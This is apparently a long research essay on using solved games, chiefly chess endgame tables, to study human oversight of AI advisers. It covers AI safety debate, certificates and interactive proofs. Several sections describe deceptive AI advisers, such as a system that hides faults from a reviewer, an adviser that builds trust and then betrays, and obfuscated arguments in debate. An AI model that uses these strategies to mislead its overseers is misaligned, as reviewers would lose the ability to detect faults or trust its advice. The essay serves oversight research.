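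With 400 steps of search per move, the stronger of two versions of the program made no mistakes in about 54,000 three-piece positions. In 20.6 million four-piece positions it made 714, or about one in 29,000. Without search it made 47,581. Again, the number of positions was a poor guide to the number of mistakes. The program made no mistakes in 2.4 million positions with a rook on each side, but 46 in 1.6 million with a queen against a rook.

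More search usually helped, though not always immediately. In one position with a king and a pawn on each side, the network without search ranked the winning pawn move highest, but searches of up to 1,600 steps chose a king move that only drew. The program switched to the winning move for good after about 2,700 steps. In this position, an overseer who gave the program somewhat more time to search would have made its answer worse.

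The results from Chomp and chess weaken the objection from size, since success in a small game evidently requires more than a short list of positions. They also show that success is harder to establish, because a tester who drew a thousand of the four-piece positions at random would have had a 97 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes.

The endgame specialist John Roycroft, who had played against an endgame table himself, gave an older reply to the objection in 1988. He argued that people handle "enormous numbers" by using patterns. His example was noughts and crosses, which has 362,880, 19,683 or 3 possibilities, depending on the constraints one applies. There are 362,880 orders for filling the nine squares, 19,683 ways to mark the board if each square can hold a nought, a cross or nothing, and three opening moves that really differ, since every first move is in a corner, on a side or in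 the centre.

Square Chomp supports Roycroft's point, because the copying trick makes the number of positions irrelevant. But this works only if someone has found a correct pattern. Code reviewers and policy advisers also use patterns, such as distrusting a program that stores passwords in plain text or a budget that assumes unusually high growth. A researcher can check a pattern against every position in a solved game, while a policy adviser can check one only against past cases.

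### Which positions to test

An experiment can test only some of the positions in a table. The simplest method is to give every position the same chance of being chosen, but the resulting sample can be very different from the positions that arise in play. Only 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions belong in *Op1*, but Lichess found that about half of the eight-piece endings in actual games do. The share is higher in games because each game starts with eight pairs of opposing pawns, and at least one pair often survives until eight pieces are left. If overseers found such positions easier than others, the sample would understate their accuracy in real games. Researchers can count both proportions, so they could correct for this by reweighting the results, as Pearl and Bareinboim do for age groups.

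In one experiment, Kong and colleagues gave agents extra training on the exact solver's choices, then tested them in whole games from the starting position and on positions reached by random moves.

| Chomp board | Games without a mistake | Random positions with a winning move found |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10 | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| 10 × 11 | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The agents appeared to have mastered only the larger board by the first test and only the smaller one by the second. The samples of random positions are small, but six failures are enough to show that the agents hadn't learned perfect play on the 10 × 11 board. Kong and colleagues suggest that training on good games left the agents unprepared for positions that good play never reaches. An overseer needs to judge such positions too, because an AI system that makes a mistake or tries to deceive won't keep to the usual positions.

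Some positions are also far more common than others. Neumann and Gros found that in games played by AlphaZero agents, a position's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, where n is its rank from most to least common and α is between 0.8 and 1. With α = 1, the thousandth most common position appears a thousandth as often as the most common one. Their Connect Four agents evaluated common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common positions mostly come early in the game and take an exact solver longer to solve.

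In an experiment that plots accuracy against depth, a model may do badly at certain depths because it has seen few such positions in training, not because they require looking further ahead. Haque and colleagues found that Leela's network, without search, made more mistakes at depths with few positions. With search, the remaining mistakes all occurred at greater depths, but their frequency did not rise steadily with depth. Haque and colleagues counted the positions in the endgame tables and left counting those in Leela's training games for future work. Researchers who train their own model could avoid the problem by using the same number of examples for each depth in the training data.

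Small games also let a model succeed by memorizing answers. A complete table of answers plays its own game perfectly but can't do anything else. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* gives an idea of how much different games depend on stored answers. A language model wrote rules for each game directly into a small network, then added stored positions until the network played perfectly. Nim, a game of removing counters from several piles, needed no stored positions. Noughts and crosses needed about 18 per thousand positions, Dots and Boxes needed 136, and the two chess endings needed all 1,000. These are upper limits, because a better builder might find rules that leave fewer positions to store. For example, Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim, needed 890 per thousand, although mathematicians have known a formula for it for over a century.

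Holding back a random tenth of the positions is a weak test for memorization, because nearly every test position will have a close neighbour in the training set, perhaps with one king a square further left, and the same move will often be correct in both. Holding back all positions beyond a certain depth, or a whole type of ending, would be a better test. Using tables too large for the model to store also helps. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so it couldn't store all 18.4 terabytes of the seven-piece tables, even though they are public and may be in its training data.

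Benchmarks for open-ended work have the same problem, as SWE-bench Verified did, but their tasks are slow to replace. One person has to write each new software task and another has to check its tests, whereas a researcher can use the seven-piece tables to draw a million positions that no one has looked at for every new experiment.

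## Opponents and best play against them

A chess position's value assumes an opponent who always finds the best reply, and its depth assumes a loser who delays as long as possible. Programmers' and scientists' work can go wrong in many ways, but usually no opponent is deliberately choosing the worst one. A game's standards of correctness and difficulty may therefore not apply to their work, however large the game is.

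### The worst case and the average case

Suppose someone has to choose between two options. Option A leads to one of three outcomes, worth 0, 10 and 10, and option B is always worth 4. If an enemy picks the outcome, A is worth 0, so B is better. If chance picks it and all three outcomes are equally likely, A is worth (0 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 6.7, so A is better.

Minimax rates each option by the worst outcome an opponent can force, and endgame tables follow this rule. Expected value averages an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an opponent picks the outcome with probability p and chance picks it otherwise, option A has an expected value of (1 − p) × 6.7, and option B becomes the better choice once p exceeds 0.4.

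Against an imperfect opponent, there can be a correct move in a position where every move loses to a perfect one. In the counter game, a player facing a pile of three always loses to a perfect opponent. If the opponent instead takes one or two counters at random, taking one is the correct move. It leaves two counters, and half the time the opponent takes only one of them, so the player can take the last and win. Taking two still loses, because the opponent takes the last counter. With best play against this random opponent, the chance of winning is 50 per cent from a pile of three, 75 per cent from six and 87.5 per cent from nine. A perfect opponent would win from all three of these starting piles.

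The ranking of positions by difficulty can change too. Take two won chess positions in which the loser has ten possible replies. In position P, nine replies allow mate on the next move and the tenth delays it for 30 moves. In position Q, every reply loses in eight moves. P is much harder by depth. But if the loser picks the reply at random, P lasts (9 × 1 + 30) / 10 = 3.9 moves on average, less than half as long as Q.

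Blunder potential, the share of available moves that are mistakes, can change even more with the opponent. If a task offers nine options like A and one like B, nine in ten are mistakes against an enemy but only one in ten is against chance. The formula that Anderson and colleagues fitted to amateur chess players would give an error rate of 38 per cent against an enemy and less than 1 per cent against chance.

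Researchers could test how much the assumption of a perfect opponent matters for oversight. They can also calculate exact values against a random opponent, by averaging over the opponent's replies instead of taking the one that is worst for the player. Overseers could then judge the same positions under both assumptions. If their accuracy followed the same pattern under both, the perfect opponent would be a weaker reason to distrust results from games.

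Human opponents make mistakes, but not at random. Miller and colleagues point out that two drawn positions have the same value even if a grandmaster would never go wrong in one and would struggle to survive in the other. The difference comes from how people think about chess, so an endgame table doesn't record it. Miller and colleagues guess that a player who followed an adviser with perfect knowledge of these values might win only 99 per cent of games against a world-class opponent, though they add that the true figure could be 90 or 99.9. To do better, the adviser would have to learn which positions people find hard.

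### Nature, attackers and negotiating partners

Most research resembles the choice against chance. When a chemist tries a new catalyst, the result doesn't depend on which outcome would disappoint her most, but she may not know the odds. If the outcome worth 0 has probability q, option A is worth 10 × (1 − q) on average, which is more than 4 only when q is below 0.6. Someone who can't tell whether q is 0.1 or 0.8, or for whom 0 would be a disaster, may reasonably choose B even if they don't think they face an opponent.

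Ordinary software also mostly faces chance. If a program fails on one in a million inputs and its users send 10,000 roughly random inputs a day, it will fail about once every hundred days, which many companies would accept. The same fault is far more serious in security work, because an attacker who finds the bad input can send it every time. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand an attacker. Superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents trained specifically to beat them, and the defences that researchers had tested by 2024 failed against newly trained attackers.

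Security is therefore the kind of open-ended work most like a solved game, though the two still differ a lot. Attackers have limited time and money, so the worst possible attack may never come. They may also use a method the defender hasn't listed, such as bribing an employee, whereas a chess player can only make moves the rules allow.

Policy usually involves several parties whose interests partly overlap. Suppose a government can propose a bold or a cautious pension reform, and a trade union can accept the proposal or strike. The numbers show how much each side values each outcome.

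| Proposal | If the union accepts | If the union strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Bold reform | government 6, union 5 | government 0, union 1 |
| Cautious reform | government 3, union 6 | government 2, union 1 |

A government that treated the union as an enemy would choose the cautious reform, because its worst outcome is 2, compared with 0 for the bold reform. But the union does better by accepting whichever reform is proposed, so the bold reform would bring the government 6. If the government treated the union's answer as a coin toss, it would make the right choice here but value the bold reform at only 3.

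Working backward from the outcomes still solves this small example, because the table states what both sides want. In real policy work, what each side wants is often in dispute. When parties with partly shared interests bargain or decide at the same time, there may also be several stable outcomes with different payoffs. A situation then has no single value that an experimenter could use as a label.

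### When the adviser is the opponent

The attacker and the union are opponents within the task. An overseer may also face an opponent outside the task, the AI system that proposes the answer. For example, a sorting task involves no opponent, but the AI system that writes the program might hide a fault from the reviewer.

This possibility makes games more relevant to research and ordinary code. Suppose a reviewer catches 99 per cent of faulty programs when the faults are honest mistakes. A system that can produce many faulty programs and predict her verdicts can submit only those she will approve, so she catches none. Her worst-case performance then matters more than her average, even though the finished program will only ever receive harmless inputs.

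An endgame table solves only the game between White and Black. It shows whether an adviser's move keeps the win, but not how best to deceive the overseer or how she should respond, because both depend on what she finds convincing.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, compared deception with incompetence in groups of four language-model agents that chose chess moves together. By a chess engine's estimate, a weak but honest member left the group about one pawn worse off by the end of a typical game, and a deceptive member left it about three pawns worse off. Warning the agents about a possible deceiver when there was none left the group about a pawn and a half worse off. Each figure comes from only 20 games per condition, and the effect of the weak member could have been due to chance. Le Mercier and his co-authors do not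 claim that the results hold outside chess.

People can also follow misleading advice in policy work. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes an experiment in which 15 people used a chatbot for cybersecurity policy tasks. The chatbot gave good advice on three tasks and then bad advice on two. Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. The participants didn't know that the chatbot might mislead them, whereas the players in most proposed chess experiments would know.

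### Turning a question into a game

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers to a question and take turns arguing. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides which one wins. Training rewards each debater for winning, so even a question about pensions becomes a two-player game.

The hope behind debate is that lies are easier to refute than the truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that the original proposal also requires the judge to vote against any debater caught lying. If lies are easier to refute, a debater who plays perfectly will never lie, because the other side would expose the lie and win.

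Chess shows how debate can help a limited judge. With 20 legal moves each turn, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, ways to play the next ten half-moves. Suppose one debater claims that White can force mate within those ten half-moves. That debater then plays White and the other plays Black, so the judge sees only one line of play. The judge needs only to check that each move is legal and recognise checkmate. If both debaters play perfectly, the first debater wins exactly when the claim is true.

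The theoretical argument for debate generalizes this example. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises it, if the debaters are optimal, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of computation could correctly answer any question in the class PSPACE. A polynomial amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

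A debate still leaves the judge with a question to decide. Suppose two debaters disagree on whether a pension reform will keep the system solvent. One cites a forecast, and the other replies that it assumes wages will grow by 2 per cent a year. The judge can look up whether the forecast assumes this, but then has to decide whether 2 per cent is realistic. If the judge tends to believe optimistic forecasts, the debater with the wrong answer may win by citing one.

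Debate gives an open-ended question opposing players and a set of turns, but a judge decides who wins instead of a fixed rule like checkmate. The game-theoretic value of a debate is therefore the verdict that a particular judge reaches when both sides argue as well as possible. That verdict matches the truth only if the judge is right about the statements on which such debates end.

Perfect debaters are another strong assumption. A dishonest debater can make an argument of many small steps, at least one of which is false, without anyone knowing which. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* calls this an obfuscated argument. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent may only be able to guess which step is false, so the judge never gets to check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions later work on "doubly-efficient"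 debate. This work looks for rules under which an honest debater needs only polynomial computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from using exponentially more.

Irving and Askell suggest that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, as cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report such a threshold for AI judges in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that debate helps people but mostly does not help weaker models.

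### Honest and deceptive chess advisers

In the chess experiment that Miller and colleagues proposed in 2020, chance would decide whether the player's adviser is honest or hostile. The player would know the odds, which would be bad enough that following all the advice would be worse than ignoring it. AI systems would fill every role at first, because they would need millions of games to learn by a method like AlphaZero's. People could later take over the player's role. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to a suggested one, so that researchers could see whether the advice had any effect.

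Sometimes an adviser is worth following even if they are probably hostile. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and the player has no idea which, a guess has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Following an adviser with a 20 per cent chance of being honest doubles that. A chess player in a hopeless position also has little to lose by following such an adviser. Miller and colleagues want to keep these cases out of the experiment because such cases don't test whether the player can tell good advice from bad.

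A hostile adviser has to find moves that look good to the player but turn out badly a few moves later, because an obviously bad suggestion would reveal that it is hostile. An endgame table alone isn't enough for this. An honest adviser can also be hard to trust, because perfect moves can look strange and a hostile adviser can copy anything an honest one says.

Miller and colleagues also describe tasks with a possibly hostile adviser but no opponent inside the task. In one, the player chooses the inputs to a mathematical function and receives its output as a reward. If she can calculate the output, bad advice only wastes her time. If she can only estimate it, a suggestion may be much better or much worse than it looks, depending on who made it. In another, she designs a cheap bridge that must survive a simulated stress test, and a hostile adviser suggests improvements that hide a flaw.

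Researchers could use these tasks to study the two kinds of opponent separately. If players handled advisers the same way whether or not the task had an opponent, it would matter less that research and ordinary code have none. If players did well only in chess, where they can ask what the other side will reply, results from chess would be poor evidence about bridges.

### Deception Chess

Miller and colleagues also suggest letting an honest and a hostile adviser argue in front of the player. Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, tried something similar with human advisers. Alex, the player, faced the chess program Komodo 12. Someone else had randomly assigned Zane to help Alex win and two other advisers to try to make him lose. The advisers argued in a text chat for about two and a half hours.

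Zane put Alex's rating at 800 to 900, the advisers' at up to 1600 and Komodo's at 1200 to 1300. Those estimates are rough, but a player 400 points weaker than Komodo should score only about 9 per cent without help. Alex won. He had concentrated on judging the moves rather than testing the advisers, and found judging moves much easier than thinking of good ones himself. He also avoided positions that looked risky, even when the advisers strongly recommended them. Yet he ended the game 70 per cent confident that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

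Luck helped Alex at move 21, when Zane supported a queen move that might have lost the game. One of the dishonest advisers thought the move was good and invented a worry that the queen would be trapped, so Alex played something else. The participants later checked with an engine and found that the worry was correct. Zane also failed to persuade Alex to play a strong pawn move near the end, because it looked like a suspicious sacrifice.

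In the second game, Max, who was new to chess, played against a weaker version of Komodo. His advisers were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He got confused about chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one they had suggested. Later, short of time, he took a rook on a dishonest adviser's recommendation, although the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. He lost his queen and the game as a result. He said afterwards that he had been sure the honest adviser was lying and hadn't realised there were two liars.

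Zane never organised a third game. One win and one loss are compatible with almost any success rate, and the two games had different players, advisers and opponents. Max may have lost because a larger gap in skill favours liars, or because of his inexperience or the clock.

Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried a quicker version in which he wrote both advisers' arguments himself. In one position, a reader questioned an honest and a deceptive adviser, then chose the deceptive adviser's move with about 75 per cent confidence. An engine judged that the reader's side would be about two pawns ahead after the honest move and about two pawns behind after the deceptive one. The reader had tested several lines but never asked the honest adviser about the capture that refuted the bad move. The advisers only answered the reader's questions and didn't reply to each other, so the honest one couldn't point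 out the capture. In a proper debate it could have, though the reader said the refutation was hard to see even afterwards.

### Whether the player's confusion counts

The organiser of the second game listed Max's trouble with notation as a confounder, something that distorts the result. One commenter objected that people who ask AI systems for help with safety research will also misread code and make mistakes in algebra. Preventing such mistakes is part of the adviser's job. An honest adviser could have stopped to explain the notation, and if fear of the dishonest advisers kept anyone from trying, that would also be a finding.

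Another commenter replied that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers, and that nobody would give a hard programming task to a grandmother who had never programmed. The objector answered that people today may understand the problem of controlling a superintelligent system about as well as that grandmother understands Python. The organiser sided with the critics of the beginner's game, arguing that people in the real situation would at least know what they wanted.

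Both positions can be right, because they concern different measurements. A misread move is noise if the experiment measures whether people can tell honest advice from dishonest advice, but it counts as a failure if the experiment measures whether the whole arrangement of player and advisers works. Further games with only honest advisers would separate the effects of misreading and deception. If beginners lost those games just as often, deception would not explain their losses.

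### Judging advice by how it turned out

A chess player can also learn from what happens after taking advice. When Alex got into a bad position, he noted who had recommended the move. One commenter thought this made the test unrealistically easy for the player and suggested testing a single move that confuses weak players but that strong players agree on. The commenter expected hindsight to be very valuable in real research, so the single-move version would show only what arguments can add to hindsight.

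It is hard to keep hindsight out of a chess discussion. Given enough time, the advisers could play whole test games against each other, and the player could copy the winner's moves. The organiser ruled this out because nobody can test a plan for a superintelligent system in a faraway galaxy before using it on Earth. But another commenter pointed out that there is no clear line between playing a test game and arguing that a move fails to one reply, which fails to another. Experimenters could limit the exchange to one recommendation from each adviser and one answer to a question.

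A ban on test games would often be too strict a model of code review, since a reviewer can run a program before approving it. It would be more realistic for a pension reform, which is harder to test in advance. An endgame experiment could let overseers see the next few moves in one version but not in another, and measure how much their success depends on seeing results.

Good results are not always evidence of honesty, either. Miller and colleagues imagine a player who opens two doors in turn, with an adviser's suggestion before each. One door hides a large prize, worth say 10, and another hides a small one, worth 2. An honest adviser points to the large prize first, and a player who finds it can trust the next suggestion, because a hostile adviser wouldn't give away 10 to prevent a gain of 2. But if another door hides a trap that makes the player lose 100 if she opens it second, a hostile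 adviser would reveal the large prize to lead her into the trap. The first success then no longer shows whether she can trust the adviser.

One of the dishonest advisers in Alex's game planned to be almost entirely honest at first, build trust and betray him later. Alex came to trust this adviser most, but Komodo's play collapsed before the betrayal could do any damage.

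## Knowing that a move is correct without knowing why

Alex and Max could ask their advisers for reasons, but an endgame table lists only values and depths, and for many positions nobody can explain why the winning move wins. Reviewers of research, code and policy spend much of their time judging the reasons behind a conclusion, so an experiment with endgames may leave out what they rely on most.

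At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson, a programmer at Bell Laboratories, demonstrated a table that gave correct moves without explaining them. He had computed about four million positions for queen against rook, an ending that masters can ordinarily win with the queen. Michie (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, recounts that two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, failed in many attempts to beat the table, although every position they faced was still a win for them. The table's defence repeatedly broke the rule players learn for this ending, which is to keep the king and rook together. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind the defence, but the only answer was that the moves were in the table.

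Berliner and Day kept the win throughout but never got any closer to mate. An experimenter who checked only whether each move kept the win would have given them a perfect score. The masters Jansen studied also had trouble making progress in this ending. An experiment on oversight therefore needs the depths in the table as well as the values, or it could reward an overseer for approving a plan that makes no progress.

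### Verdict, certificate and explanation

A verdict is just the answer, for instance that a position is won. A certificate is a record that lets someone check the answer, even if they don't understand why it is correct. An explanation gives the reason, and usually helps with other cases too.

In the counter game, "a pile of 301 is won" is a verdict. A certificate could be a list of 101 instructions: leave 300 counters, then 297, then 294, and so on down to zero. Anyone can confirm that the player can always carry out the next instruction, whatever the opponent does, without noticing what the numbers have in common. The explanation is that the player can take two counters when the opponent takes one, and one when the opponent takes two, so each round removes exactly three. This also covers a pile of 3,001, and it suggests leaving multiples of four if players could take up to three counters.

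An explanation can be useful without proving that a move is correct. The advice to keep the king and rook together makes sense because the king protects the rook, and it works well enough between human players, but the endgame table contains exceptions.

### How long a proof of a win is

Chess books used to treat two bishops against a knight as a draw in general. In 1983 Thompson's table showed that the bishops win from all but a few positions, though the win can take 66 moves. Someone who distrusts the table might ask to see such a win written out in full. The proof needs only one move for White at each turn, but it has to answer every reply by Black. If Black has three replies at each of 65 turns, the number of lines is

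3⁶⁵ ≈ 10³¹.

A computer that read a billion lines a second would need about 300 trillion years to read them all. Yet the whole table has only about 250 million positions, because many lines reach the same positions and the table stores each position once. The same is true of the counter game. From a pile of 300, the opponent's choices produce 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) lines, and the 101 instructions cover all of them.

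A practical certificate therefore lists positions and, for each one with White to move, gives White's move and the number of moves left. A checker confirms that every Black reply leads to another listed position with a smaller number, or that the game is over. Without the numbers, White could go round in circles forever, always in a won position, like Berliner and Day. A computer can easily check 250 million positions, but a person checking one a second without a break would need about eight years.

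A certificate for one starting position can leave out any position that White's chosen moves avoid, but this may not save much. The computer science blog post *can we solve chess one day* (2010) describes a 99-move win in which both kings wander all over the board, so the line passes through a wide range of positions. It adds that nobody knows how to solve a single endgame position with much less work than computing backward through the whole ending.

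Someone also has to check the table. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) knew of only one way to validate a table, which was to build a second one from scratch and compare the two. A program can also check a finished table by comparing each entry with the entries one move later. This exposes errors in the original computation if the checking program implements the rules of chess correctly.

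### Checking a claim without reading every line

A checker can sometimes verify a claim without reading the whole certificate. In an interactive proof, the checker questions a prover who may have enormous computing power and may be lying. The checker chooses some of the questions at random, so the prover can get a false claim accepted only by luck.

The main technique works on sums. Take the formula

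g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy.

A formula in x and y has the values 0, 1, 2 and 6 when x and y are each 0 or 1, so the total is 9. Suppose a prover claims that the total is 10. The checker asks for a formula in x alone that adds the results for y = 0 and y = 1. The correct formula is 7x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9, which would expose the lie. The prover instead offers 8x + 1, whose values add up to 10.

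The checker now picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 41 for g(5, 0) + g(5, 1), but the correct sum is 36. To defend 41, the prover claims that g(5, y) = 19y + 11. The checker picks y = 7 and calculates g(5, 7) directly, getting 122. The prover's new formula gives 144, so the checker rejects the claim.

This works because two different straight lines cross at most once. If the checker picks at random from a million numbers, a false formula has at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching the true one in each round. Adding the four numbers directly would have been quicker in this example, but a similar formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ values to add. The checker would need only 100 rounds to check that total, with at most a one-in-10,000 chance of accepting a false one.

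Logic can take the same form. If 1 means true and 0 means false, multiplication acts as "and", and 1 − x means "not x". A long chain of sums and products can then express the claim that White has a move such that, for every Black reply, White has another move, and so on to a win. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) used a refined version of the method to prove that a prover can convince a checker who has only polynomial time of the answer to any question in PSPACE, the class that also appears in the theory of debate. The checker ends up almost certain that White wins, but knows no more about how to play the position than someone who had only been told the result.

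Shamir's prover may need exponential time. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) shows how to avoid this for computations with a modest number of stages, each of which could be split among many processors. The prover's work is then polynomial in that of the original computation, and the checker's work grows mainly with the number of stages. Retrograde analysis has this form because each pass can process all positions at once. A 66-move win takes about 130 passes, so a short interactive proof of it is possible in principle.

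On larger boards the number of passes can become enormous. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) proved that perfect play in chess on an n × n board requires time exponential in n. A single prover could then convince a polynomial-time checker only if PSPACE contained every problem solvable in exponential time, which most specialists doubt. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved a theorem showing that two provers who can't communicate could do it.

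All of these methods also require claims that can be written as an exact formula. They don't help with fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether a forecast of wage growth is realistic.

### Roycroft against the table

A certificate is enough to check whether a position is won, but a player who wants to win it needs something shorter. In October 1984 Roycroft set out to learn the ending of two bishops against a knight. He was a strong player below master level, but he had spent his life studying endgames and edited a magazine about them. He had played perfectly in an earlier test on rook against knight. For the first part of the project, he could use any help except the table, though he was allowed twelve sample lines that others had already taken from it.

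In 1985 he won eight of ten test positions and abandoned the other two after about 70 moves. Perfect play would have taken 38 per cent as many moves as he used.

Later summaries call Roycroft's success limited, while Michie and Hayes-Michie credit him with "at least partial mastery". Both descriptions can be right, depending on how success is measured. He won 80 per cent of the positions in an ending that the books had called a draw, but he took more than two and a half times as long as necessary. This ending has no pawns, and capturing the knight practically finishes it, so a win that took more than fifty moves would have been a draw under the fifty-move rule in an ordinary tournament. He also played only ten positions, and eight wins out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

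Roycroft also tried to put the winning method into words. He divided a 66-move win into five phases:

1. White frees a king or bishop that Black has hemmed in, which may take a dozen moves.
2. Over about 14 moves, White forces Black out of the centre. Black sets up a defensive formation near a corner, which Kling and Horwitz had described in 1851.
3. In about eight moves, White reaches one of only four positions that drive the black king out of the formation for good.
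4. White prevents Black from setting up the formation in another corner, which takes over 20 moves.
5. In the last dozen moves, Black loses the knight.

Roycroft called the fourth phase "complex, fluid, lengthy and difficult", and described it as slow and mysterious. His explanation is weakest for this phase, which makes up about a third of the win. The other phases give a player something to aim for, and the 1851 formation is something to prevent.

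Such knowledge may have helped at least one grandmaster. *A Database as a Second* describes a game between Jan Timman and Jon Speelman at the 1992 Linares tournament, which they adjourned in a position that could lead to this ending. Timman prepared with published computer analysis and won. A single game can't show how much of his win came from general ideas, memorized moves, or Speelman's mistakes.

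### Thirteen masters and a 71-move win

Michie and Hayes-Michie next chose an ending they considered even harder to understand, queen against two bishops. Roycroft sent thirteen chess masters, analysts and endgame specialists an example of the longest possible win, which takes the queen's side 71 moves. Four of them were grandmasters, including Timman and Speelman. He asked them all to describe the main features of the play, for example by dividing it into phases, and enclosed his own five phases as a model.

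Only three replied, and they asked not to have their names published. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the other ten. That may be true, but busy people also ignore letters, so the missing replies are weak evidence for it.

The three replies are more informative, because they explain the same 71 moves so differently.

| Where the phases end | What the white king does |
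|---|---|
| No special phases | Plays little part, while the queen wins more or less by herself |
| Moves 5, 24, 60 and 71 | Escapes from checks, marches to the centre and then helps the queen attack from the other side |
| Moves 10, 43 and 71 | Keeps watch, like a shepherd whose dog (the queen) drives the sheep into a pen |

The master who found no phases listed four features instead, such as sudden long moves by the queen, and ended by asking how White would win if Black's king had gone to a different square at move 33 or 34. A single line of best play cannot answer such questions because it includes only one Black reply to each White move.

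The man who wrote the longest reply doubted his own account. Players think in short manoeuvres, he said, so people who translate a computer's play for humans "invent" phases, and he asked whether these were really there. He recognised each manoeuvre from earlier endings but could see no pattern that told a player which one to use next, and he suspected that none existed. In his view, the computer's most important lesson was that the queen can win except against a particular defensive set-up that analysts had studied since the eighteenth century. He valued this result more than any explanation he could give for it. Players who knew it would keep trying to win where they might previously have agreed to a draw.

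None of this shows whether any of the three explanations works. To test them, Michie and Hayes-Michie could have given each one to a different group of players and compared the groups' results on new positions. Even an explanation with invented phases might have helped the players.

### Simple rules for slower wins

Michie's laboratory also worked on programs that invent concepts from examples. In one session, a user gave the program CIGOL two illegal positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. The program first proposed that every position with the white king on the c-file, the black king on the d-file and the white rook on h1 was illegal. After the user rejected this, the program proposed a new relation linking 4 to 5 and 5 to 6, which the user named "adjacent". Beginners already know that kings may not stand next to each other, so the session didn't test whether a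 program could find a concept that people lack.

Such a concept may not exist. Dubuque (1996), in a mailing-list message titled *brute-force vs. intuition in math & chess*, conjectured that perfect play is essentially random and too complex for people to grasp, and that a huge table might be its shortest description. His example, taken from Michie (1990), *Brute Force in Chess and Science*, was a queen-and-pawn against queen ending. In one optimal line, the white king travels around the board more than once before the pawn can safely promote.

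Henry Baker replied on the same list that a program searching every possibility is much shorter than the table. Such a program could fit on a page or two and be easy to check, but nobody could carry it out by hand. Marc Le Brun objected instead that even if perfect play has no simple description, simple rules might force the win a few moves more slowly.

In *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2009), Guid, Možina and colleagues found rules of that kind for bishop and knight against a lone king. This win is notoriously awkward because White can force mate only in a corner of the bishop's colour, and it can take 33 moves. A learning program looked for rules that fitted the table. When it got a position wrong, a chess expert explained what mattered in that position, and the program searched for a better rule that used the explanation. If the new rule failed elsewhere, the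 program showed the expert the counterexample.

The result was an ordered list of ten goals, with mate at the top and others below it, such as confining the black king near the correct corner or pushing it to the edge. White pursues the highest goal it can force, and if it can force none, it keeps the kings close together by default. With a search of six half-moves, the strategy gave mate in all 100 test positions. The average length was between 32 and 38 moves, well within the fifty-move limit.

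Unlike the phases in the letters to Michie and Hayes-Michie, these goals produced wins when a program followed them. But the program also searched six half-moves ahead without mistakes, which a club player can't do. Three chess teachers approved of the instructions, but Guid and his co-authors do not report a trial with students, which would have shown whether people could use the goals as the program did. Human experts also already knew how to win this ending, so the program's success is weak evidence about endings such as queen against two bishops.

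### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people learned concepts found in AlphaZero's internal activity. The network computes a long list of numbers for each position, and they defined a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. Positions that score high in that direction serve as examples of the concept.

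The researchers kept a concept only if it was teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another version of the network, one that didn't already choose the right moves, could learn to do so from the examples. It was new if it appeared in AlphaZero's games but was largely absent from human games.

Four leading grandmasters then solved a set of positions, studied examples along with AlphaZero's calculations, and solved some new positions. All four agreed with AlphaZero's choices more often on the new positions than on the first set. They received no explanation in words, but they could compare several positions where AlphaZero gave up material or made a quiet move and work out what the positions had in common.

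With only four players, practice or an easier set of positions could account for part of the improvement. The grandmasters' answers were also judged against AlphaZero's moves, and AlphaZero doesn't play perfectly, so they may have learned some of its mistakes. Researchers could avoid this by repeating the experiment with concepts from an endgame table. They could then check whether students who agreed with the teacher more often had also become more accurate.

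### From chess to control rooms

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought these endings had lessons for society. In *The Creative Computer*, he expected cheap memory to tempt people into building huge tables of questions and answers in many fields. A chemist might ask why a pattern from an instrument indicated a certain compound, and learn only that the table listed that answer. Michie considered this annoying but fairly harmless, and even hoped it would goad chemists into developing new theories.

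Tables that tell people what to do worried him much more. He imagined an automatic system for air traffic control that suddenly rerouted flights to Dallas, or an air defence system that reported twenty approaching missiles. Supervisors would have to decide whether the system was malfunctioning or had found something as odd but correct as separating the king from the rook. If it couldn't give reasons, they couldn't tell. Michie and Hayes-Michie repeated this concern about air traffic control and nuclear accident warnings.

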